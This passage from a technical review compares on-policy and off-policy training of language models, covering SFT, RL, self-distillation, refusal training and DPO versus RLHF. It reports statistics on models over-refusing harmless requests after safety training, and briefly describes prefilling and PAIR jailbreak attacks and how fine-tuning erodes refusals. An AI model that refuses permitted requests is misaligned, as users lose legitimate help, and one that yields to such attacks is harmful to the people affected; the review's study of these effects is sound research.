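where H is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution. For tokens that the model samples itself, φ averages zero. A token with a probability of 1% has a φ of zero if the model is undecided among 100 equally likely tokens, but about −4.5 if the model gives the other 99% to a single rival. Their loss reduces the weight of tokens with a very negative φ.

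To rewrite the data, they combined the predictions of two copies of the model, one with the correct answer in its prompt and one without. When the informed copy is certain of the next token, its prediction dominates. When it is uncertain, often about style, the uninformed copy has more influence. They rewrote the data only for problems the model had failed and kept its own answers to the others.

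All methods used the same set of maths questions. On competition problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 33.5% before training, 30.1% after SFT on DeepSeek R1's solutions and 36.6% after SFT on the rewritten data. Filtered self-training with one attempt per question reached 33.9%, so most of the gain from the rewritten data came from adding solutions to problems the model couldn't yet solve. Combining the rewritten data with the new loss gave 36.2%, slightly less than using the rewritten data alone.

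The benefit hardly extended beyond maths. On general reasoning, the model's score fell from 61.8% to 59.9% after ordinary SFT and to 60.3% after SFT on the rewritten data. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with DPO and other offline methods, but not with online RL. The preprint says the results surpass those of the offline methods, while the abstract of the conference version of *Towards On-Policy SFT* calls them "on par".

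Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, left the SFT loss alone and changed only the demonstrations. Their procedure has three steps:

1. The model sees an expert's solution and writes its own version.
2. A program cuts that version at a random point, and the model writes a new ending, again with the solution in view.
3. The new text replaces the old if the model would have been more likely to write it without seeing the solution.

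The procedure repeats the last two steps many times as the answer grows. In its ideal form, it samples from the starting model's distribution with the wrong answers removed. In the theory of *RL's Razor*, this is the always-correct distribution closest to the starting model. In practice, always keeping the likelier text pushes the answers further towards common phrasing.

The maths experiment on Qwen2.5-3B included a GRPO run, which makes it possible to measure the gap.

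| Test | Before training | SFT | SFT on rewritten data | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, three hardest levels | 31.5% | 24.3% | 49.5% | 45.7% |
| GSM8K | 57.9% | 45.5% | 78.2% | 80.8% |
| AMC competition | 13.3% | 10.0% | 27.7% | 24.9% |

Rewriting closed 93% of the gap on GSM8K and all of it on the other two tests. The paper reports a larger lead on MATH-500, but the GRPO model scored only 31.3% on that test, below its score on the hardest levels of the same dataset. This suggests a problem with reading its answers. The researchers also tuned SFT but ran GRPO with default settings.

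The gap may have been unusually easy to close. The original solutions were so terse that SFT on them made the model worse, and the maths experiment didn't test having the model restate each solution just once. In chemistry, a single restatement gave 61.3%, about the same as SFT's 61.8%, while the full procedure gave 66.0%. On medical questions, the two kinds of rewriting scored almost the same, 45.7% and 45.8%, and on-policy self-distillation did slightly better.

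The most informative result comes from a control in which Karan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chemistry solutions rewritten to suit a different model, OLMo 3. Accuracy fell to 57.3%, below that of ordinary SFT. The rewriting therefore helps only if it brings the text closer to what the model being trained would write. It doesn't require fresh samples or negative weights, although the expert solutions supply the information about correctness that a reward would otherwise provide.

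### As many answers as RL

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that earlier comparisons gave SFT too little data. In a typical set-up, RL trains on eight answers to each problem and SFT on one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths and tested it on twelve sets of tasks from other areas. RL raised the average score there from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct answer per problem did worse than RL, whether the answers came from the larger Qwen3-14B or from the RL-trained model.

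SFT on about 39,000 correct answers, the number RL had produced, came close to RL. With about 98,000 wrong answers added to match RL's total number of answers, SFT did about as well as RL. Training on a mixture of 90% text from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B did better than RL.

SFT gives wrong answers the same positive weight as right ones, so knowing which answers were correct cannot explain the last improvement. Hou and colleagues suggest that wrong answers still contain useful steps. They also found that larger datasets cover more rare solution methods, and models trained on these datasets use those methods more often on other tasks.

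But the best data came mostly from a model already trained with RL. The reward had therefore shaped the text used to train the final model, as it does with RL teachers in on-policy distillation. The experiment shows that SFT can pass on generalization that RL produced, but not that SFT could have produced it alone.

Some of the original gap may also come from answer format. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, the model scored 45.7% after RL but 1.1% after SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers. Guessing would give about 10%, so the SFT model must often have failed to produce an answer that could be scored. This benchmark accounts for 3.7 points of the difference in the twelve-task average.

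Training length and data quality also affect how well SFT generalizes. According to *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), SFT on long reasoning first lowers performance on other tasks and later raises it above the starting level, so a short run can make SFT look worse than it is. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the SFT data to narrow the generalization gap between SFT and RL in models that handle images.

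### Strategies that work and strategies in the demonstrations

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory consistent with the importance of rare methods. Its simplified model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. A correctness reward strengthens every strategy that solves a training problem, while SFT strengthens only the strategies in the demonstrations.

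Suppose that algebra and casework both solve two training problems, but the teacher uses casework each time. On a new problem that is equally similar to both, the starting model chooses casework 50% of the time, algebra 20% and trial and error 30%. The theorems predict the following:

- If only algebra solves the new problem, RL raises its probability to 0.20/0.70, or about 29%, and SFT lowers it to zero.
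- If only trial and error works, both methods lower its probability to zero.
- If algebra had solved only one of the two training problems, RL would also have dropped it, because casework would have had more support.

RL therefore keeps the strategies that work most widely across related training problems, but these may not include the one a new task needs. The theory assumes training to convergence, unrelated training problems and a KL penalty that shrinks towards zero. With no penalty, the model collapses onto the successful strategies that were most likely at the start, the same drift as in the example with terse and long answers.

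The paper's experiments also contradict any simple ranking of RL and SFT. After RL on the same maths problems, the scores of Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT moved in opposite directions on many other tasks. An SFT version of the Qwen model beat the RL versions on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. SFT caused wider losses overall, but its learning rate was fifty times that of RL.

In the theory, a reward matters because it reinforces working strategies that a teacher never demonstrated, and sampling matters because the model must produce a strategy before the reward can reinforce it. Hou and colleagues found that demonstrations covering more strategies can provide some of the same benefit.

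### Training towards a written constitution

Generalization of values is harder to test because there is no answer key. *Dense, on-policy, or both?* (2026), a small study by the AI model hosting company Baseten, used a shortened version of the constitution that Anthropic wrote to describe how its model Claude should behave. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on prompts about violence, incitement and privacy, and never showed it the constitution. They then tested it on 50 nonsensical questions from unrelated fields, where an honest model should object to the premise.

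| Method | Who writes the answers | Signal | Change on nonsense questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy self-distillation | The student | Token scores from a copy that sees the constitution | Clear improvement |
| Off-policy self-distillation | The copy that sees the constitution | Token scores from the same copy | None |
| RL (GRPO) | The student | One score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None |
| SFT on answers that the base model revised and judged | The base model | The finished answer, as a target for every token | None |

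The improved model still answered sensible versions of similar questions, so it had not simply learned to refuse. Comparing the two kinds of self-distillation suggests that the source of the answers matters, and comparing self-distillation with RL suggests that the signal matters too.

Both comparisons are confounded. Baseten applied the same self-distillation objective to the teacher's text, but Piskorz and colleagues found that this direction of KL works better on a student's own text, so the off-policy arm may have failed because of its loss. The RL judge scored correctness and tone, so its reward differed from the teacher's token scores in content as well as density. The study also covers only one small model, and with 50 questions, a rejection rate near one half has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

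The content of the alignment data also affects how far values generalize. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) found that training on stories of AIs behaving well and documents about Claude's constitution improved behaviour in very different situations. Training directly on cases like those in a test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

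## Refusals that survive further training

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken those refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that even harmless training data can do this. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reported the same effect in two open models fine-tuned on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, although harmful data weakened refusals more. In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), Shang, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.7B model on GSM8K for one epoch, and the share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 2.6% to 14.2%.

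Refusal is a skill the model learned earlier, so on-policy training might preserve it along with other old skills. Chen and colleagues included two safety benchmarks, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, in their study of forgetting, but they reported only an average over all the old skills, which doesn't show what happened to refusals.

### Refusals after RL on maths and code

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, tested refusals directly by giving Qwen2.5 models five sets of harmful requests before and after RL with verifiable rewards. For SFT, they tested two public reasoning models, OpenThinker-32B and s1.1-32B. The fairest comparison is between these two and the RL model that also starts from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The table gives the share of answers that a classifier judged harmful.

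| Requests | Number | Starting model | RL on maths | SFT (OpenThinker) | SFT (s1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad mixture (I-BeaverTails) | 1,000 | 9.9% | 15.7% | 27.5% | 50.3% |
| Hate speech | 178 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 5.6% | 20.2% |
| Controversial topics | 40 | 5.0% | 2.5% | 5.0% | 30.0% |
| Physical safety | 100 | 16.0% | 14.0% | 35.0% | 29.0% |
| Harmful questions (Q-Harm) | 100 | 10.0% | 12.0% | 33.0% | 45.0% |

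Compared with the starting model, the share of harmful answers pooled over all the requests is 4.0 percentage points higher after RL, 15.2 points higher in OpenThinker and 34.3 points higher in s1.1. RL did much less damage than the other two, but it did some, since the share on the largest test rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, an increase of about four times its standard error.

In Cho and colleagues' main result, harmful answers fell by an average of 3.2 points across six RL models, but the fall came entirely from two models that started as Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Before RL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave harmful answers to 63% of the requests in the largest test, so it had few refusals to lose. In the other four models, harmful answers rose by an average of 2.4 points.

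Cho and colleagues credit the verifiable reward for the difference between RL and SFT, but their comparison can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the sampling. Other groups had trained the two SFT models with their own data and settings, and the learning rate alone can change how much a model forgets. Filtered self-training on the same maths problems would have kept the model's own samples while changing how the reward was used. RL with a random reward would have tested whether the reward's content mattered.

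### Why a maths reward puts little pressure on refusals

Cho and colleagues also derive a condition under which RL leaves safety unchanged. For a given prompt, they assume that each answer follows one of a finite number of paths. Path r has a probability g(r) of earning the reward and a probability s(r) of being safe. As in the first section, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β reweights each path by w(r) = exp(g(r)/β). The change in the probability of a safe answer is then

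change in safety = Cov(s, w) / E[w]

where Cov is the covariance and both quantities are averages over the starting model's answers. Cho and colleagues present the size of the right-hand side as an upper bound, but the algebra makes the equation exact. If safety and success are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change.

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 60% of the time. If refusing and complying earn the same reward, it still refuses 60% of the time after training. If refusing earns 1 and complying earns 0, with β = 0.5, the refusal rate rises to about 92%.

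A maths reward meets the condition almost automatically. Nearly every answer to a maths problem is harmless, so answers to the training prompts hardly differ in safety. Harmful requests don't appear in training, so no answer to them earns more reward than another.

However, this reasoning treats each prompt separately, and fine-tuning on maths weakens refusals because what a model learns on one prompt carries over to others. The same reasoning would wrongly imply that SFT on maths demonstrations doesn't affect refusals. The theorem therefore explains why a maths reward doesn't directly favour harmful answers, but not why RL has smaller side effects than SFT.

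On-policy sampling may well help with those side effects, because the model isn't also learning another author's style. But a reward that depends on whether the model refuses would test whether sampling preserves refusals more strongly than a reward unrelated to them.

### Training on a reward for refusing

Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, used such a reward. They wanted models to follow a written safety policy, and a stronger language model generated requests that violated it. They then compared three ways of training:

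- SFT used safe answers written by the stronger model.
- GRPO used the model's own answers, scored by a reward model that saw the policy.
- On-policy self-distillation also used the model's own answers, but a copy with the policy in its prompt scored each token.

The table averages their results over three models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. General ability is the average score on two knowledge tests and one maths test.

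| Training | Harmful answers | Safe requests answered | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9% | 94.3% | 40.1% |
| SFT | 5.8% | 78.3% | 35.3% |
| GRPO | 5.5% | 82.5% | 39.8% |
| Self-distillation | 4.9% | 89.7% | 40.5% |

GRPO changed the models' refusals about as much as SFT did, even though it trained the models on their own answers. It also reduced the share of safe requests they answered by nearly 12 percentage points. On-policy training didn't preserve the old boundary between answering and refusing when moving it raised the reward. The covariance formula implies that on-policy training also removes refusals when harmful compliance is rewarded.

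The general scores look more like the earlier results on forgetting. SFT lowered them by 4.8 points and GRPO by 0.3, so training on the models' own samples may have protected abilities mostly unrelated to the reward. But SFT and GRPO also used different signals, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sampling.

GRPO and self-distillation both used the models' own samples, but the models answered 7 percentage points more of the safe requests after self-distillation. Its denser signal could plausibly explain the difference. PolicyAlign also selects the prompts on which the policy changes the model's behaviour most, and this selection may have helped.

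### Three ways to teach a reasoning model to refuse

Reasoning models often become worse at reasoning when developers train them to refuse, a cost known as the safety tax. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, compared three methods that use prompts from the same dataset of harmful and harmless requests:

- **SafeChain** uses SFT on safe answers from a 70B model.
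- **ThinkSafe** uses SFT on answers from the starting model itself. For harmful requests, an instruction in the prompt steers it towards refusing, and a classifier discards unsafe answers.
- **OPSA** has the current model answer without any such instruction. A frozen copy that does see an instruction supplies its probabilities for each next token.

They applied all three to each of five models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using the same learning rate and number of epochs. The results are averages over the five models.

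| Method | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.1% | 0.7% | 68.3 |
| SafeChain | 41.3% | 1.6% | 63.8 |
| ThinkSafe | 17.2% | 9.9% | 64.8 |
| OPSA | 12.5% | 7.0% | 67.9 |

Switching from SafeChain to ThinkSafe changes the source of the training answers but keeps the SFT loss. The rate of harmful answers fell by 24 points, while the reasoning score rose by only 1. The training answers also differ in content, because ThinkSafe's instruction explicitly encourages refusals. Refusals of harmless requests increased too, which suggests that this difference in content accounts for some of the gain in safety. Training on SafeChain's demonstrations raised Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful answers from 27.3% to 34.0%.

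ThinkSafe's training data is still off-policy. The starting model generates the answers once, and it generates its refusals under a prompt that the trained model won't be given.

OPSA differs from ThinkSafe in both the samples and the signal. The student writes fresh answers, and the teacher's full set of next-token probabilities replaces a single target token. Reasoning recovered by 3.1 points, and harmful answers fell by another 4.7. Fu and colleagues attribute the improvement to on-policy training, but to test that, they would need a version in which OPSA's teacher scores ThinkSafe's fixed answers.

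The instruction given to the teacher also matters. Fu and colleagues searched 30 candidate instructions for the one that most often turned the model's unsafe answers into safe ones. In a separate test on three models, they trained students with instructions whose success rates ranged from 9% to 78%. The better the instruction worked on the teacher, the fewer harmful answers the students gave. The students always wrote their own answers, so the difference came from the teacher's signal.

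OPSA had its clearest advantage against prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the beginning of a compliant answer and makes the model continue it. These attacks succeeded 8.2% of the time against the 8B DeepSeek model after ThinkSafe and 0.4% after OPSA. The teacher's strongest corrections fall within the first ten tokens of an answer, which usually determine whether the model helps or refuses. Against PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps revising the request, OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models.

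Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EOPSA*, compared ThinkSafe and OPSA again on three reasoning models. Both methods lowered the average reasoning score from 68.0 to 66.4. Models trained with OPSA handled 92.9% of harmful requests safely, compared with 81.0% for ThinkSafe, but they also refused 9.9% of harmless requests, compared with 3.2%. In these runs, OPSA made the models more inclined to refuse in general and had no advantage over ThinkSafe in reasoning. This study and Fu and colleagues' study used different training settings and partly different models and tests, so the cause of their disagreement is unclear. Still, the benefit to reasoning looks much less certain than Fu and colleagues' results suggest.

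### Late tokens and copied style

Liu and colleagues identify two weaknesses in this kind of teaching. One affects long answers. When the student has already written much of a harmful answer, the teacher scores the next token given that text and is less likely to favour a return to safety. Its scores on late tokens can then reinforce the harmful answer.

The other weakness is that the instruction changes the teacher's style as well as its willingness to refuse. About 8% of tokens accounted for more than 80% of the divergence between teacher and student. Of those tokens, 71% were unrelated to safety, including punctuation, function words and alternative phrasings, and they accounted for about half of the group's divergence. A student can therefore spend much of its training learning the style the teacher uses when told to be careful.

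EOPSA addresses each problem with a separate change. It limits the length of the student's answers until the teacher can rescue at least 75% of longer ones, and it trains only on tokens where the teacher moves towards caution or refusal. Liu and colleagues tested the two changes on Qwen3-1.7B.

| Training | Harmful requests handled safely | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 62.8 |
| Ordinary on-policy self-distillation | 83.5% | 60.5 |
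| With limited length | 86.1% | 60.5 |
| With safety-related tokens only | 89.2% | 61.2 |
| With both changes | 91.2% | 61.7 |

Limiting length improved safety but not reasoning, while selecting tokens improved both. The reasoning gains are only suggestive because they are small compared with the variation between runs on the individual tests. The safety results are clearer, as the choice of tokens to train on made a difference of several points with the student writing its own answers throughout.

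*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) restricts the signal even further, to 50 vocabulary entries closely associated with refusing. The teacher is the same model with a refusal direction added to its internal activity. This direction is a pattern found by comparing the model's responses to harmful and harmless requests. With only 100 harmful prompts, harmful answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 4.6% to 1.5%, and its average general score went from 68.9 to 69.2. Harmful answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell only from 3.8% to 3.5%.

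### Making refusals last through later fine-tuning

Cho and colleagues compared different kinds of later training. Shang and colleagues kept the later training fixed at one epoch of SFT on GSM8K and instead varied how the model had learned to refuse.

The main teacher used by Shang and colleagues, SafeLM-1.7B, learned about safety during pretraining. Its developers had rewritten moderately unsafe web pages as safer text and turned the worst ones into refusal dialogues and educational articles. The resulting refusals survive further training, but the model's general performance is weak. After the usual post-training, it averaged 27.4% on four general benchmarks, compared with 48.0% for SmolLM2-1.7B, a similar model with ordinary pretraining. Shang and colleagues tried to give SmolLM2 the durable refusals without lowering its general performance to that level.

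| How the model learned to refuse | Attack success before GSM8K | Attack success after GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on safety and chat data | 2.6% | 14.2% |
| On-policy distillation from a teacher with ordinary safety training | 1.8% | 15.8% |
| Off-policy distillation from SafeLM | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| On-policy distillation from SafeLM | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| Safety pretraining (SafeLM itself, after post-training) | 0.2% | 0.8% |

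Refusals survived further training only when the student learned from the safety-pretrained teacher, SafeLM, on its own samples. On-policy distillation from an ordinary teacher did no better than SFT, and neither did off-policy distillation from SafeLM. The effect of sampling therefore depended on the signal, which is the kind of interaction described in the first section. The student also kept its general abilities, averaging 48.2%.

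Before the maths training, the two students of SafeLM had nearly identical attack success rates, 0.2% and 0.3%. After it, one student's rate had risen by 5.0 points and the other's by 15.2, a difference that an evaluation before the training would have missed.

Shang and colleagues suggest that because SafeLM rarely writes harmful text, a student trained only on its answers gets little practice in turning away from harmful text. When the student writes the answers, some begin to go wrong, and the teacher can correct them. They found that where the original SmolLM2 would have written harmful words, on-policy distillation reduced the probability of those words much more than off-policy distillation did.

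The comparison is confounded because the on-policy arm used reverse KL divergence and the off-policy arm used forward KL. In the experiments by Piskorz and colleagues, a student's resistance to its teacher's Spanish depended on the combination of text source and KL direction, so the loss may explain part of the difference here too. All the results also come from a single safety-pretrained teacher.

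The advantage was smaller in larger students from another model family. After the GSM8K training, attack success was 11.9% for a Llama-3-8B student of SafeLM, compared with 16.7% for the same model with ordinary safety training. SafeLM's SmolLM2 student also lost its advantage over the model with ordinary safety training when Shang and colleagues replaced at least 20% of the GSM8K examples with harmful ones. They used SFT for all the later training on GSM8K, so it is unclear how much the more durable refusals would add if that training were RL with a maths reward, which seems to do less damage than SFT.

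## Offline and online training on the same preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO) can start from the same human judgments, but the model writes new answers during training in RLHF and usually doesn't in DPO. Comparing the two methods therefore allows a closer look at the role of sampling.

Both methods start with pairs of answers to the same prompt and a label for the better one. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, describe RLHF as two steps. Developers first fit a reward model r, usually a language model that outputs a single number, so that differences in reward match people's choices:

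P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

If people prefer one answer to another three times out of four, its reward should be higher than the other's by ln 3, or about 1.10. In the second step, the model generates its own answers, the reward model scores them, and RL trains the model to score higher, with a KL penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model π0.

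DPO merges the two steps. As the first section explained, the best policy under such a penalty multiplies each starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. Solving that formula for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π0(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

where Z(x) is the rescaling factor. It depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. Putting the rest into the formula for people's choices gives the DPO loss for a better answer y_w and a worse answer y_l:

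loss = −log σ( β · log[ π(y_w|x) / π0(y_w|x) ] − β · log[ π(y_l|x) / π0(y_l|x) ] )

A developer can compute this loss using only the probabilities that the model and a copy of it from the start of training assign to two existing answers. A language model can assign a probability to any text, so the answers can come from people, other models or earlier versions of the same model.

The loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers in a preference pair. If training halves the probability of the better answer and cuts the worse one's to a tenth, the ratio rises fivefold and the loss falls, even though both answers have become rarer. The probability they lost has moved to answers outside the pair, and the loss is the same whichever answers gained it.

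### New answers need new labels

Offline preference training uses a fixed set of preference pairs, whereas in online training the model usually writes new answers at every update. In semi-online training, a copy of the model writes the answers, and developers sync it with the current model at a set interval of updates.

Researchers use "offline" and "online" differently. If the starting model writes all the answers once, some call the training offline because the pairs never change, and others call it online because the model wrote them. It is more useful to classify pairs by whether they come from other sources, the starting model, or a model that is updated during training.

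New answers also need labels. If people or an automatic checker label them, the online method gets new information as well as new samples. If a reward model trained on the original pairs labels them, the online method gets many more labels but no new human judgments, and any bias in the original preferences can carry over into the new labels.

### Five explanations for the gap

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled comparison in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. A "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters labelled every offline pair in place of people. The researchers then trained a smaller preference model on those pairs and used it to judge the policy's new answers in the online arm. Both arms used IPO, which is related to DPO but trains the policy toward a fixed gap between the two answers instead of an ever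 larger one.

The offline labels therefore came directly from the stand-in for people, while the online labels came from an imitation of it. Online training still generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and its best results were higher on all four datasets. The researchers tested five explanations for this gap.

| Explanation | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Online training covers more varied answers | Save every pair from an online run, shuffle them and train offline | Little improvement, except on one chat dataset |
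| The offline answers are too poor | Train offline on pairs from the finished online model | Only slightly better than the starting model |
| Policies judge answers less accurately than preference models | Compare each policy's accuracy as a judge with the quality of its answers | Preference models judged better, but accuracy didn't predict quality |
| The loss is at fault because it contrasts two answers | Fine-tune only on the better answer of each pair | The gap remained on two of three datasets |
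| The models are too small | Train policies with up to 11 billion parameters | The gap shrank slowly |

The shuffling test is the most informative. Tang and colleagues confirmed that with the pairs in their original order, the offline run repeats the online run exactly. Shuffling keeps every answer and label but breaks the match between each answer and the version of the model that trains on it. On most of the data, this removed the online advantage, so new labels cannot fully explain that advantage. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, which suggests that slightly outdated samples are good enough.

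This conclusion depends on the loss. With fine-tuning on only the better answers, shuffled data worked about as well as online training. Timing may matter most when training also lowers the probability of some answers. One possible reason, based on the zero-gradient identity, is that lowering the probability of answers the model rarely writes moves it in a direction that fresh samples would not. The larger IPO models were also less sensitive to shuffling on two of three datasets.

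The finished online model's answers were much better than the starting model's, so their quality does not explain why offline training on pairs of them did poorly. Offline training worked best when at least one answer in each pair came from the starting model. In every kind of run, the better answers in the original dataset became less likely during training, and the drop was steepest in offline runs.

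### An answer that no pair constrains

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) returns to coverage with a theoretical argument. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The starting model gives A and B a probability of 49.5% each, and gives C, which is gibberish, 1%. Every labelled pair compares A with B, people prefer A three times out of four, and β is 1. Any policy that makes A three times as likely as B then minimizes the DPO loss, however likely it makes C.

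| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | KL from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 74.25% | 24.75% | 1% | Lowest possible | 0.13 |
| Mostly gibberish | 7.5% | 2.5% | 90% | Lowest possible | 3.83 |

RLHF distinguishes the two policies because it estimates the KL penalty on the model's own answers. Nine out of ten samples from the second policy are C, and each one gets a large penalty. That policy would be the best one under RLHF only if the reward model scored C about 6.4 higher than A, which would mean predicting that people prefer gibberish by about 600 to 1.

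Song and colleagues turn this into two conditions. Under global coverage, no policy can make any answer more than M times as likely as the starting model does, so the starting model must give every answer a probability of at least 1/M. In the example M is 100, but for long texts it can be enormous. Partial coverage requires such a limit only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the starting model. They prove that DPO needs global coverage for a performance guarantee, while partial coverage is enough for RLHF.

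The proof for RLHF assumes that the reward model's scores are bounded. Without a bound, a reward model that was never trained on C could give it an enormous score, and RLHF would fail on the same example. In practice, developers often clip or normalize rewards.

The example also shows what the DPO loss permits, which may differ from what training produces. If each answer had its own adjustable score, comparisons of A and B would not change C's score, and C would end at about 0.9%. In a real model the answers share parameters, so training on one pair can make unrelated answers more or less likely, which can help or hurt.

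Song and colleagues tested their argument with HyPO, a method that keeps the DPO loss on offline pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated on fresh, unlabelled answers. On a task of summarizing Reddit posts, a 2.8B model trained with HyPO had a win rate of 50.5% and a KL of 49, compared with 44.4% and 69 with DPO. When a Llama 3 model was trained on general chat data, DPO lowered its score on the conversation benchmark MT-Bench from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

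HyPO's gains came without any labels for the new answers. Fresh sampling may not explain all of these gains, because HyPO also adds a second restraint on how far the model moves. HyPO's win rate in summarization remained below published results for PPO, a standard RL algorithm that scores new answers.

### Refreshing the model that writes the answers

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied the sampling more cleanly. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and changed how many updates passed before they refreshed the copy of the model that generated the answers. The same scorer labelled the answers in every arm, and even the offline arm used answers from the starting model. They also ran GRPO, a standard RL loss, for comparison.

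For maths, the scorer checked the final answer, and each DPO pair contained a randomly chosen correct answer and a wrong one. For open-ended chat, a fixed reward model scored the answers, and each pair contained the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, the two chat benchmarks in the table, use a language model to judge answers.

| Training | Updates between refreshes | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
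|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | No refresh | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

In maths, refreshing every 100 updates was as good as refreshing after every update. In chat, an interval of 100 made training unstable, while an interval of 10 recovered nearly all of the online advantage on AlpacaEval but only 4.8 of 12.2 points on Arena-Hard. Samples can evidently be somewhat out of date without much loss, as in Tang's shuffling test, but how old they can be depends on the task and the benchmark.

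The choice between DPO and GRPO mattered less than refreshing the training data. The two methods scored within a point of each other on MATH-500, and each scored higher on one of the chat benchmarks. This suggests that much of DPO's usual disadvantage comes from its data. The SimPO arm in the four-way comparison of forgetting could not show this.

The chat results are better evidence on the effect of sampling than the maths results, because the reference model π0 stayed fixed in all the chat runs. In the maths runs, the researchers refreshed π0 in the online and semi-online DPO arms but kept it fixed in the offline arm. When they kept it fixed in online maths training, answers could become extremely short and accuracy fell. However, chat training went through the same 1,000 prompts up to 48 times, so if the offline arm reused one set of answers, its lower scores may partly reflect repetition.

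The new labels also provide different information in the two tasks. Each maths label adds information about whether an answer is right. The chat labels come from a fixed reward model, so they add information about that model's preferences, which people may not share. Answers grew longer during online chat training, which the researchers attribute to the reward model's bias towards length. AlpacaEval corrects for length, so longer answers probably do not account for the whole gain.

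In the same study, online DPO on chat prompts lowered MATH-500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%, even though the model trained on its own answers throughout. When the researchers added maths problems with a correctness reward to the same training, accuracy reached 57.3% and the chat scores improved too. On-policy sampling alone therefore did not preserve the model's maths ability. They ran this test only with online DPO, so it doesn't show whether offline training would have lowered accuracy more.

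### When judging is easier than writing

It is puzzling that online training helps at all when a reward model supplies the labels. The reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs it learned from, and sampling from the policy adds none. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF and DPO reach the same policy under ideal conditions, including exact optimization and a reward model and policy that can represent the same set of rewards.

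They also analyse SPIN, which treats demonstrations as the better answers and the model's own samples as the worse ones. In a version with a linear loss, all the samples get the same negative weight. By the zero-gradient identity, the samples then have no effect on the average update, so the method is equivalent to SFT.

In practice, the equivalence between RLHF and DPO did not hold. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, either offline or online, with the DPO loss and the same settings in both arms. The offline arm used human-labelled pairs of summaries from a variety of models. In the online arm, the starting model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the human-labelled pairs ranked them, and the starting model was then trained with DPO on the best and the worst. The online arm's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, although it used no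 new human labels.

As a control, the researchers replaced the offline pairs with summaries written by the starting model and labelled by GPT-4o. The first round of online training then did roughly as well as offline training. This suggests that the original gap came from the source of the answers, although GPT-4o also judged the final summaries, which may have favoured offline training. A further round on new summaries from the DPO-trained model still improved the results, so refreshing the samples also helped.

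Swamy and colleagues attribute the advantage to the difference between judging and writing. For example, judging a route through a maze only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while walking the maze from anywhere requires knowing the right direction at every junction. If the rule for judging is simpler, a model can learn it from fewer examples. RL then searches only among policies that are best under some simple rule, while offline DPO searches among all policies.

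In summarization, two observations support the premise. Reward models predicted held-out preferences more accurately than policies trained on the same pairs. Also, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

The theory also implies that the online advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. The researchers tested this in two ways:

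- With summaries of only two words, online training improved on offline DPO by about one percentage point at most.
- With a reward for matching the words of a particular human summary, online training brought no improvement.

Both results fit the theory, but other explanations fit them too. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full ones, so a set of offline pairs covers them better, and Song's coverage argument also implies a smaller gap. In the second test, the reward model was not given the human summary it was supposed to match. Its labels may have been inaccurate, in which case training on them would not help.

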